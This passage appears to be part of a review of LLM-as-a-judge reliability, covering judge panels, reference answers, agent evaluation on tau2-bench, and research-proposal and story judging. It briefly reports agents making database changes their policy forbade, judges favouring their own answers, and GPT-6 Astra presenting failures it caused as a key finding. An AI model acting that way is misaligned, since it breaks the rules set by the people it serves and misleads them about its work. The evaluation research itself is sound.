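Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's score reflects this ceiling, not a weakness of the model. That is plausible, but the averages don't prove it. GPT-4.1 could be making mistakes on cases where physicians agree and making up for them on cases where physicians are split, as Claude 3 Sonnet did on the sentence pairs that Elangovan and colleagues studied. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest reporting the two kinds of case separately.

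### When a panel of judges helps

One remedy for an unreliable judge is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tried this on chatbots' replies to people with symptoms of psychosis. They turned published case descriptions into 16 first-person messages and collected replies from four models. With psychologists and psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes/no criteria, such as whether the reply validates a delusion or fails to suggest professional help. Two people judged all 64 replies on each criterion, agreeing with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements to reach a consensus.

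| | Kappa with the human consensus |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.68 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.56 |
| Majority of the three | 0.74 |

The panel did no better than Gemini alone. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose three judges make mistakes independently and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is then right about 90% of the time:

3 × 0.8² − 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.90

If one judge on a panel of three is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, the majority is right only 87% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best one. The other two would each have to be right more than 75% of the time for the panel to beat the best judge. Real judges also share some of their mistakes, which further reduces the benefit of using a panel.

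In the study by Buckley and colleagues, the three leading judges combined agreed with physicians less often than one of them did alone. On the landmark cases, agreement fell from 68% for Gemini alone to 44% for the three combined. On the journal cases, it fell from 87% for GPT-5 alone to 83%.

Panels have some good results in medicine. Li and colleagues note that medical panels cluster near the top of the agreement range they report, although those panels mostly had well-defined tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which a panel agreed with clinicians slightly more than clinicians agreed with each other (intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43). They attribute this to the panel's consistency rather than better judgment. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining judges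 improved agreement only a little.

A panel of LLM judges is worth trying when its members are about equally good and tend to make different mistakes. It is also useful when nobody knows which judge is best, since following the majority is usually safer than picking one judge at random. But with even a small set of expert labels, a researcher can find the best judge and may not need the others.

Using a panel doesn't make up for a vague criterion. In the psychosis study, the panel's kappa was 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. The first criterion requires finding a recommendation in the text, while the second requires deciding when sympathy or advice starts to build on a false belief. These figures are rough, with 64 replies per criterion, but the gap is very large.

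The study also doesn't show that judges match clinicians. Clinicians helped write the criteria, but the two people who applied them had no clinical training. The study is better evidence that a model can apply an expert's written criteria about as well as a careful lay person can.

### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

Agreement within a panel can also be misleading. *NORMASTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) studied searches of the rules and regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors, who help maintain the collection, rated 812 query-document pairs, covering 46 queries, as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian model, rated the same pairs, each with two prompts.

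| Raters compared | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Two auditors | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Two judges | 0.63 to 0.91 |
| A judge and an auditor | 0.32 to 0.53 |

The range for judges is inflated because it counts the same model with two different prompts as two judges. Those same-model pairs produced the values of 0.82, 0.83 and 0.91. Even so, the lowest agreement between any two judges was higher than the highest agreement between a judge and an auditor.

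The judges evidently share a standard that the auditors don't, and part of it is leniency. Of the documents they rated, the auditors called between 57% and 67% irrelevant, while GPT-5 mini called only about 26% irrelevant. Even on the 360 pairs that every auditor considered irrelevant, GPT-5 mini agreed only about half the time and DeepSeek about three-quarters of the time.

The auditors also knew things that weren't in the documents. One query was for the "rules of procedure", which could mean the rules of the court or of its training institute. Someone who works at the court has a view about which rules people usually want, and whether an amendment to them is a useful result. The auditors received their guidelines orally at a meeting and decided for themselves what each query meant. A model that is given only the query and the text has to guess, and similar models are likely to make the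 same guesses.

Adding more judges of this kind would make the labels more consistent without bringing them closer to what the auditors wanted. A researcher who looked only at the judges' agreement with each other would wrongly conclude that the judges' labels were at least as reliable as the auditors'.

The shared leniency did less damage to rankings. Fernandes and colleagues used each set of ratings to rank 15 search systems. On nDCG@10, which rewards a system for putting the most relevant documents near the top, the judges' rankings had Kendall correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 with the ranking from the auditors' combined ratings. On recall, the share of relevant documents in the first ten results, the correlations were 0.77 to 0.85. Single auditors ranged from 0.54 to 0.94 on nDCG@10, though the two with the lowest correlations had skipped about 90 to 100 pairs each. Eight of the 15 systems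 were also versions of the same search method, so the ranking was a limited test.

In *MedRealMM* (2026), a test based on Chinese online medical consultations, three judges agreed with a panel of physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The judges and physicians applied identical criteria to the same responses. The Brazilian study covered a different field and used different models, but another obvious difference is that everyone in *MedRealMM* had detailed written criteria for each case.

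### The field or the written criteria

Agreement between judges and experts varies widely within mental health, which suggests that the field itself doesn't cause the gap between them. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between a judge and experts on one measure of psychosocial safety, and 0.48 for GPT-4o on counselling responses. In the psychosis study, a single panel went from near-perfect to poor agreement on the same replies when the criterion changed. How clearly the criteria can be written down predicts these results better than the field does.

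Experiments with instructions support the same conclusion. Google Research found that people evaluating health answers agreed with each other more when they answered precise yes/no questions than when they used rating scales. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues had models score reports on oil and gas drilling. Detailed instructions drawn from experts' practice, including how much weight to give each kind of error, brought large models' scores much closer to the experts' than a simple prompt did. Small models did worse with the detailed instructions because they misapplied the criteria.

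But a written rubric doesn't contain everything the expert knows. In the study by Buckley and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 gave very different scores even though they all had the physicians' rubrics. The researchers then trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores for between 2 and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 percentage points, and on three of the five tasks it matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other. Putting five scored examples in the prompt didn't have the same effect, and on one task it lowered agreement from 76% to 67%. The scores evidently contained information about how these physicians applied the rubric that the rubric left out. That information may include the habits of a small panel as well as sound clinical judgment, so a judge trained this way could disagree with other physicians.

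Criteria can also be precise but wrong for the place where they are used. Hisada and colleagues compared HealthBench criteria that a model had translated into Japanese with versions that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicines, guidelines and emergency services. Among the criteria the physicians changed, 17.7% of verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the judge graded the same thing again. The ranking of models stayed broadly the same, so looking only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

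No study here compares several fields while varying how much of the expert's standard is written down, so this explanation is tentative. Narrow yes/no questions may also be easier for reasons other than being well specified. Still, the evidence favours treating specialist judging as separate tasks. A judge can reasonably check whether a reply recommends seeing a doctor, once someone has tested it on that criterion. Deciding whether the advice is right for a particular patient still needs an expert, unless experts have scored enough similar cases to show that the judge applies their standard as they do.

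## Judging correctness, close contests and the work of agents

Whether advice suits a patient is partly a matter of opinion, but the answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong. This makes grading easier only if the judge knows the right answer or can work it out. Otherwise it has to rely mostly on how the answer reads, and a wrong answer can also sound confident and set out its steps.

### Solving the problem before grading it

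In the maths test from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy than giving GPT-4 its own solution as a reference. They told it to solve the problem before grading, which removed more than half of its errors:

| How GPT-4 graded | Wrong verdicts out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 14 |
| Told to solve the problem first, then grade | 6 |
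| Shown its own solution, written before it saw the answers | 3 |

GPT-4 worked through the problem in both the second and third methods, but in the second it could already see the answers it was about to grade, and it often made exactly the same mistakes. Twenty gradings are too few to show that the third method is better than the second, but the fall from 14 to 3 is too large to be luck.

The third method works only if the judge's own solution is right, and the test doesn't show what happens on questions too hard for the judge.

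### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) tested this directly. Its researchers collected 1,200 model responses to questions from MT-bench and to 160 new questions on business and finance, and people marked each response as right or wrong. Five models then judged the responses with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the human verdicts for four of the judges, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

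| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | Right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi 4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
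| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a reference, every judge did much worse on questions it had got wrong. A second set of judgments had lower kappas overall, but GPT-4o's kappa again fell sharply, from 0.46 to 0.16. Giving a judge its own answer, the remedy from 2023, helped when that answer was right but otherwise had no effect or made its judgments worse. A human reference removed most of the gap. With one, even the small Qwen model judged the questions it couldn't answer far better than GPT-4o did without one.

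An overall agreement figure can hide this problem. Suppose a judge can answer 90% of the questions in a test, and agrees with people 95% of the time on those and 60% on the rest. Its overall agreement is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 91.5%. But the hardest 10% may be the questions that separate the best models, and on those the judge does only a little better than chance.

Part of the benefit of a human reference in this study comes from giving the judge the same reference as the people it was compared with. Those people were instructed to treat the references as correct even if they noticed an error. This does no harm if the references are right, but *No Free Labels* notes that many of the reference answers supplied with MT-bench were wrong.

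When the researchers deliberately gave judges wrong references, the judges marked many correct responses as wrong. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than an unrelated one or none at all. GPT-4o sometimes flagged the error. In one case, the reference had mixed up annuities and IRAs, two American retirement products, and GPT-4o pointed out the mistake and passed the correct response anyway. The researchers saw this only with GPT-4o.

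References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed worked about as well as human-written ones, so a team can have a model draft the answer key and pay experts only to correct it. The drafting model shouldn't then judge its own responses, because judges wrongly passed their own responses more often than other models' responses. The gap was especially large when the reference was the judge's own answer or when there was no reference.

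### Short answers and long ones

How much a reference helps also depends on the length of the answer. Doostmohammadi, Holmström and Kuhlmann (2024), in *How Reliable Are Automatic Evaluation Methods for Instruction-Tuned LLMs?*, tested GPT-4 on 20 tasks, from filling in a missing word to writing titles and paraphrases. Three people scored each output from 1 to 3 for correctness, and GPT-4 did the same with and without a reference answer. They measured agreement by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that GPT-4 ordered as people did. If people gave both outputs the same score, the pair counted as agreement only if GPT-4 did too.

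| English tasks | GPT-4 with reference | GPT-4 without reference | ROUGE-L (word overlap with reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Long answers | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| All | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

People gave both outputs the same score in about 56% of pairs, so a judge that gave every output a 2 would have a pairwise accuracy of about 0.56. Without a reference, GPT-4 scored 0.62, which is barely better. With a reference, GPT-4 did very well on short answers, but so did ROUGE-L, which takes almost no compute.

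Removing the reference mostly affected GPT-4's verdicts on wrong answers. For outputs that people gave the lowest score, its agreement with them fell from 88% to 65%. For outputs they gave the highest score, agreement was 81% with a reference and 84% without. GPT-4 still recognised good answers but now rated many bad ones as good, as we would expect from a judge that relies on how an answer reads.

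On some long tasks the reference caused the opposite error. A story can have many good titles, but GPT-4 was too strict with those that differed from the reference title. It could also be too lenient even when it had a reference. One task asked for a paraphrase with as many changes as possible, and GPT-4 often gave full marks to outputs that changed very little, such as one that only replaced "bring" with "take". Doostmohammadi and colleagues conclude that people are still the best judges of free-form answers, though GPT-4 was the only model they tested as a judge.

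### A weaker judge with the answer key

With a good reference, a judge can grade a model that is better than itself. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, test how well AI systems remember long records of an agent's actions. The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and replies yes or no. On 300 answers by GPT-5.2, it matched the human labels 92.67% of the time:

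| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 190 | 7 |
| Judge: incorrect | 15 | 88 |

These counts give a kappa of 0.83. The judge failed 7% of the correct answers and passed 7% of the incorrect ones. When Qwen3-32B took the test itself, it scored about 52%, while GPT-5.2 scored 72%. It could still grade the stronger model because comparing an answer with a key is much easier than finding the answer in a record that may run to hundreds of thousands of words.

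As in *No Free Labels*, the people also had the key, so the 92.67% shows that the judge can apply a key as people do. Zhao and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed, so it isn't clear whether the judge reached human level. That figure matters less here, though, because the key determines most of the verdicts.

### Pairs in which only one answer is right

Agreement is higher when one of the competing models is much better than the other, partly because the better model's answers usually read better too. *JudgeBench* (2024) removes most of that difference in how the answers read. It uses hard questions with checkable answers in maths, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. According to *J4R* (2025), which built a broader test of the same kind, *JudgeBench* has one strong model answer each question several times, then pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Both answers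 are therefore in the same style, and each question is one that the model sometimes gets wrong.

GPT-4o was often only slightly better than guessing on these pairs, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers, picked the correct answer 59% to 64% of the time.

A simple model shows how weak these results are. Suppose a judge picks the right answer whenever it can solve the problem, and guesses otherwise. If it can solve a share s of the problems, its accuracy is

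s + (1 − s)/2 = (1 + s)/2

If a judge is right on every pair it can settle and guesses on the rest, an accuracy of 60% means it could settle only 20% of the pairs. On the MT-bench comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time when ties were left out. Most of those comparisons didn't depend on finding a subtle mistake.

LLMBar, another set of pairs, tests whether judges can tell an answer that follows the user's instructions from a tempting one that doesn't. *No Free Labels* reports that the most capable judges agreed very closely with people on it, so tempting bad answers alone don't explain the difficulty. A judge can usually check whether an answer follows instructions by comparing the two, but may have to redo a proof or calculation to check it.

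Newer judges do better on pairs with one correct answer, though the evidence is indirect. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked high on *JudgeBench* in the 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, but that ranking doesn't show how often its verdicts were right. In *FormalRewardBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 picked the correct formal proof about 77% of the time, averaged over both orders. By the same simple model, it could settle 54% of the pairs. That is far better than near-guessing, though on a different test. Its verdicts still depended on the order of the proofs, so it evidently couldn't tell which proof was right in many pairs.

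This matters more as models improve, because their wrong answers become harder to tell from right ones. *No Free Labels* warns that a judge's verdicts become less useful as the model it grades becomes more capable relative to the judge. Programming is a partial exception, since code can often be tested by running it, which reduces the need for a judge. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tests judges on pairs of good and bad code built from 1,055 contest problems.

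### Agents that break the rules politely

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a company's booking system, to carry out a task in many steps. Its work is harder to judge than a single answer because the conversation can go smoothly while the agent does something wrong in the database.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The benchmark's own scoring mainly compares the final database with the state it should be in. Im ran 2,160 conversations and had the judge pass or fail each one from its transcript, without access to the correct final state. When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations.

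Even 56.2% agreement overstates how well the judge told passes from failures. The benchmark passed 53.4% of the episodes, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with it that often. GPT-4.1-mini nearly did that, passing about 96% of episodes, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark failed. Kappa between the judge and the benchmark, calculated from these counts, is 0.07.

The judge's leniency also explains much of its consistency, since two sets of random verdicts with the same pass rate would match about 90% of the time. Even high consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both runs can make the same mistake. When two pass-or-fail verdicts on an episode differ, exactly one is right, so with 98.2% agreement the average accuracy of the two runs can be at most 99.1%, but it could be close to zero.

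The same is true of agreement between different judges. In *ARE-bench* (2026), which tests agents on research tasks, a DeepSeek judge and a Qwen judge gave the same verdict on 92.76% of 9,874 checklist items. In 648 of their 715 disagreements, Qwen passed the item and DeepSeek failed it. Qwen must be too lenient or DeepSeek too strict, but there were no human labels to show which.

Im did collect human labels for 120 of the tau2-bench episodes. Two people, one of them Im, separately decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, followed the company's policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. They then settled their disagreements. In 11 episodes, the agent had made a change that the policy didn't allow, such as cancelling a booking when it should have refused. The judges in this table saw the full transcripts:

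| Judge or rule | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) | Agreement with people on whether the task was handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 | 58% |
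| Simple rule | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 | 82% |

The simple rule checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change and left it unchanged otherwise. It scored perfectly on forbidden changes because all 11 episodes, by definition, contained an unexpected change, which is what the rule detects. A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent's decision about changing the database was wrong in any way. The rule caught 24 of these, the benchmark's scoring caught 40, and GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34. GPT-4.1-mini caught between 6 and 9, depending on what it was shown.

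Before discussing any episodes, the two people agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of them. The comparison with the judges is rough, because only the judges' percentages are weighted to represent all 2,160 episodes. Even so, GPT-4.1-mini was clearly below the human figure, and GPT-5.6 Sol probably was too. The two people agreed less often on whether the agent had followed the policy: on 65% of episodes at first and 74% after they had clarified the criterion, with a kappa of 0.31. On this question, neither the judges nor the rules did better than answering "yes" every time.

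### What newer judges have fixed

GPT-5.6 Sol, a reasoning model from 2026, did not have the older judges' strong bias towards passing. On whether the agent had handled the task correctly, GPT-4.1-mini wrongly passed 40% of all episodes in the main experiment and wrongly failed 2%. Sol wrongly passed 13% and wrongly failed 13%. But it still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 80%, and even 30% is far too high for a judge meant to catch such changes.

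Sol needs the policy to recognise a forbidden change, but having it made Sol so strict that its verdicts were less useful. Without the policy, Sol failed 64% of the episodes with a wrong decision about the database and 20% of the fully correct ones. With the policy, it failed 96% and 73%. This is possibly because people had agreed to ignore slips that the agent later corrected, while Sol may have counted them. If so, some of its 40 wrong failures come from a different reading of the policy. Im didn't test this, but it would be worth telling the judge explicitly which slips to ignore.

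Judges seem to agree with people more on narrower questions. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday tasks, uses the newer GPT-6.1 Sol to decide whether the agent's work meets specific criteria. On 278 decisions with an agreed human verdict, the judge matched that verdict 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. It wrongly passed 12 of the 76 criteria that people failed, and wrongly failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. The results on safety criteria were less reassuring. People confirmed 10 of the 17 failures the judge flagged, and it missed another 3.

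*ShellBench* differs from Im's study in both the judge and the type of question, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the newer model. The earlier evidence on specialist rubrics suggests that narrow criteria account for some of it. Leaving out decisions without an agreed verdict also makes the figure slightly higher than it would be on all the agent's work.

A newer model also can't check evidence that it doesn't receive. Im tested a safeguard in which GPT-4.1-mini reviewed each change before the agent made it. In one episode it rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. The database had returned the order's status, but it came at character 950, and the software cut each message to 800 characters.

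Judges can also miss faults in an agent's steps when the result looks right. Im cites a 2026 study in which judges found only 45% of such faults when the agent's final answer was correct. The benchmark's own scoring has a similar weakness, because it checks the final state rather than how the agent got there. Fixed rules can also be too strict. In AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,302 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites, rule-based scoring counted fewer successes than experts did. For agents that can spend money or delete records, it makes sense to use fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and have people check a sample of the episodes the judge passes.

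## Judging research and creative writing

Experts often disagree about which of two research projects is more worth doing or which of two stories is better, and nothing settles these questions the way a company's policy can settle whether an agent should have cancelled a booking. When a judge disagrees with experts, its ratings may therefore be worse than theirs or may just reflect a different taste.

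### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The best model matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, while other researchers matched them on an estimated 77%.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 proposals that people had written for a four-month research fellowship at Anthropic and had it infer a question that might have led to each one. They added some questions of their own and kept 45 in all. The model then wrote new proposals in response, and the team kept three for each question.

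Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored these 135 proposals, four researchers to each question. They first worked alone, giving each proposal an overall score from 1 to 5 and rating their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their scores. Baig and colleagues could then compare a researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion. Researchers could also give two proposals the same score, which avoids some of the problems with forced choices that Guerdan and colleagues described.

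### How the human figure reached 77%

The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched the preferences of the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion alone did not bring the two pairs closer together. Overall agreement went from 53% to 49%, and neither figure is clearly different from guessing. The 68% that Baig and colleagues highlight covers only the 65 of 353 comparisons that a researcher was strongly confident about after discussion. Among confident judgments, the rise from 59% to 68% is small enough to be luck. The evidence is therefore better for combining discussion with a confidence filter than for discussion alone.

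The next filter kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. It raised agreement on confident judgments from 68% to 83% but left fewer than 20 comparisons. To get more, the team also compared proposals written for different questions, which was possible because all the overall scores use the same scale. Among these pairs, the filter raised agreement from 64% to 79%. The team then limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

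When two proposals answer different questions, often no outside researcher has scored both. The team therefore picked one outside score at random for each proposal and counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. Suppose the outside researchers gave proposal A scores of 3 and 4, and proposal B scores of 2 and 4. Of the four equally likely draws, two favour A, one favours B and one is a tie. Ties don't count, so the outsiders prefer A with probability two-thirds.

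The 77% comes from this method and covers 85 of the 92 pairs. When Baig and colleagues used only outside researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but they could do that for only 50 pairs. They think the first method slightly underestimates agreement, because people differ in how they use a five-point scale.

Both figures cover only pairs on which a confident researcher saw a clear difference. On proposals in general, researchers agreed hardly more than half the time. The team also tested its filters on the same ten people's scores, so 77% may be a little high for other researchers.

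### The models' results

The 19 models in the main test scored between about 41% and 60%, with a margin of roughly 10 points either way, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. If 19 judges guessed independently, we would expect the best to score close to 60%, so Fable's lead is not much evidence of skill by itself. Better evidence is that, with more reasoning, its score rose from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. Of the five models tested at different levels of reasoning effort, only Fable improved in both formats.

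Baig and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Given its overall score of 60%, this implies that it matched them on only about 4 of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question, well below chance.

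The instructions probably explain much of this. The rubric told both the researchers and the models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, yet the question seemed to drive 42% of the models' predictions on same-question pairs, compared with 5% on the others. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. So some of the models' errors came from applying the wrong criterion, which is easier to fix than poor judgment. Swapping the order of the two proposals also moved some models' predicted probabilities by as much as 25 points.

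The way the team produced the proposals may also have made the test unusually hard for models. Opus 4.6 helped filter them over several rounds, which presumably removed many that a model can identify as weak. The remaining proposals would then differ mostly in ways that models are bad at detecting.

### Whether anyone had enough time

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. The proposals were modelled on fellowship projects that last four months and can use $15,000 of computing a month. Nobody would normally commit to such a project after ten minutes' thought, and some of the disagreements look like they were due to haste. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work.

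The comparison may also be unfair to the models, which did worse than researchers who had talked to a colleague first but had no one to discuss the proposals with themselves. Discussion might not have helped the models, because a reasoning model can already consider arguments for both sides before it answers, and extra reasoning did little for most of them. But it would be cheap to test this by having several models debate each pair, and web searches might help them find earlier work that even some researchers had missed.

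### Weak proposals that pass

Judges may do better on a narrower question, such as whether the planned experiments can test the hypothesis. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this with 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and plan and left out the results. The team labeled the proposals using the conference reviewers' soundness scores. They kept only papers on which reviewers broadly agreed and dropped those with middling scores, which left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

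With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted 74.0% of the weak proposals on average. A stricter prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong:

| Judge | Weak rejected, ordinary prompt | Sound accepted, ordinary prompt | Weak rejected, strict prompt | Sound accepted, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.5% | 98.9% | 87.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
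| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.7% | 98.1% | 76.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.2% | 97.2% | 72.2% | 66.4% |
| Average of all 12 | 26.0% | 91.8% | 80.1% | 36.2% |

Averaging the two success rates for each prompt measures how well a judge tells good proposals from bad, regardless of how lenient it is. A judge that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses would get 50%. Across the 12 models, the average is 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, so the strict prompt mostly replaced wrong acceptances with wrong rejections. Some models did improve, such as Claude Opus 4.6 (from 63% to 69%) and Gemini 3 Flash (from 59% to 68%), which suggests that they could recognise more weak proposals than they had been rejecting. GPT-5.4 reached 70% with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

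The average judge would be of little use as a filter. Weak proposals make up 42% of the collection, and they would still make up about 37% of the proposals the average judge accepted with the ordinary prompt.

The reviewers had read the full papers, so disappointing results could have lowered their opinion of a plan that had looked reasonable beforehand. To check this, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled weak, so hindsight doesn't explain most of the leniency. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the labels don't measure how often two researchers would have agreed.

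### Models' own mistakes

One model wrote all the proposals in *TASTE*, so a judge's preference for its own work could not bias the comparison between them. But a research team may want a judge to choose between a model's work and a person's, and the judge may then have to spot the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

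Some of that standard is house style. In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow but still produced a crowded chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. Another organisation might mind the crowding less. Other failures had nothing to do with style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the models' output so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A judge that makes this kind of mistake is unlikely to catch it when reviewing its own work.

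### Stories

The early evidence on creative writing was less favorable to model judges than the evidence on research. *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2024) adapted a psychological test of creativity into 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Ten creative writing experts applied them to 48 stories, some by professional authors and some by language models. The experts agreed moderately with each other on individual tests. The team also tried several models as judges, including GPT-4, but no model's verdicts correlated positively with the experts'.

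Those models are now old, but newer ones did not immediately solve the problem. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu combined five sets of human preferences into a test with 4,729 judgments of writing quality. Leading models, including some with strong reasoning, barely beat guessing. A model the team trained specifically to assess writing reached 74%.

General models did much better at predicting what readers on Reddit liked. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from 2,480 pairs of stories posted there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the readers' favourite 73% of the time. Models trained on other pairs from the site reached 78%. The two tests used different stories and chose their pairs differently, so the gap between near-guessing and 73% can't be attributed to the audience alone. The gap does fit the pattern in other fields, where model judges agree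 more closely with the public than with specialists.

Training helped in both cases, so the labels contained a pattern that the general models had missed and another model could learn. That pattern may reflect a better sense of quality or the habits of the people who supplied the labels.

### Poor taste or a small group's taste

The labels in *TASTE* have the same problem. The ten researchers all came from either MATS, a fellowship for people entering AI safety research, or Constellation, a research centre. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers' views may not be typical of the field. When shown examples of the researchers' preferences, the models often took the shortcut of checking which techniques a particular researcher liked, which isn't what most people mean by research judgment. This shortcut raised some models' scores but not others'.

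The recorded discussions help to show how much of the disagreement was about taste. A model sorted the reasons, so the percentages are approximate:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
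| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only the second reason is plainly a matter of taste. Trying a technique can in principle settle different expectations about it, and careful reading would remove many of the misunderstandings. So a judge could be right about a proposal when most of the researchers are wrong, and the judge would lose marks on *TASTE* for disagreeing with them.

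Still, researchers who had not discussed a proposal together matched the final labels far more often than the models did. They evidently shared some standard that the models' judgments did not reflect. It is unclear whether researchers elsewhere share it.

One way around the problem is to score judgment by its results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This suggests that at least one current model has some research taste. But Sherburn supplied the problems, so the test didn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth working on.

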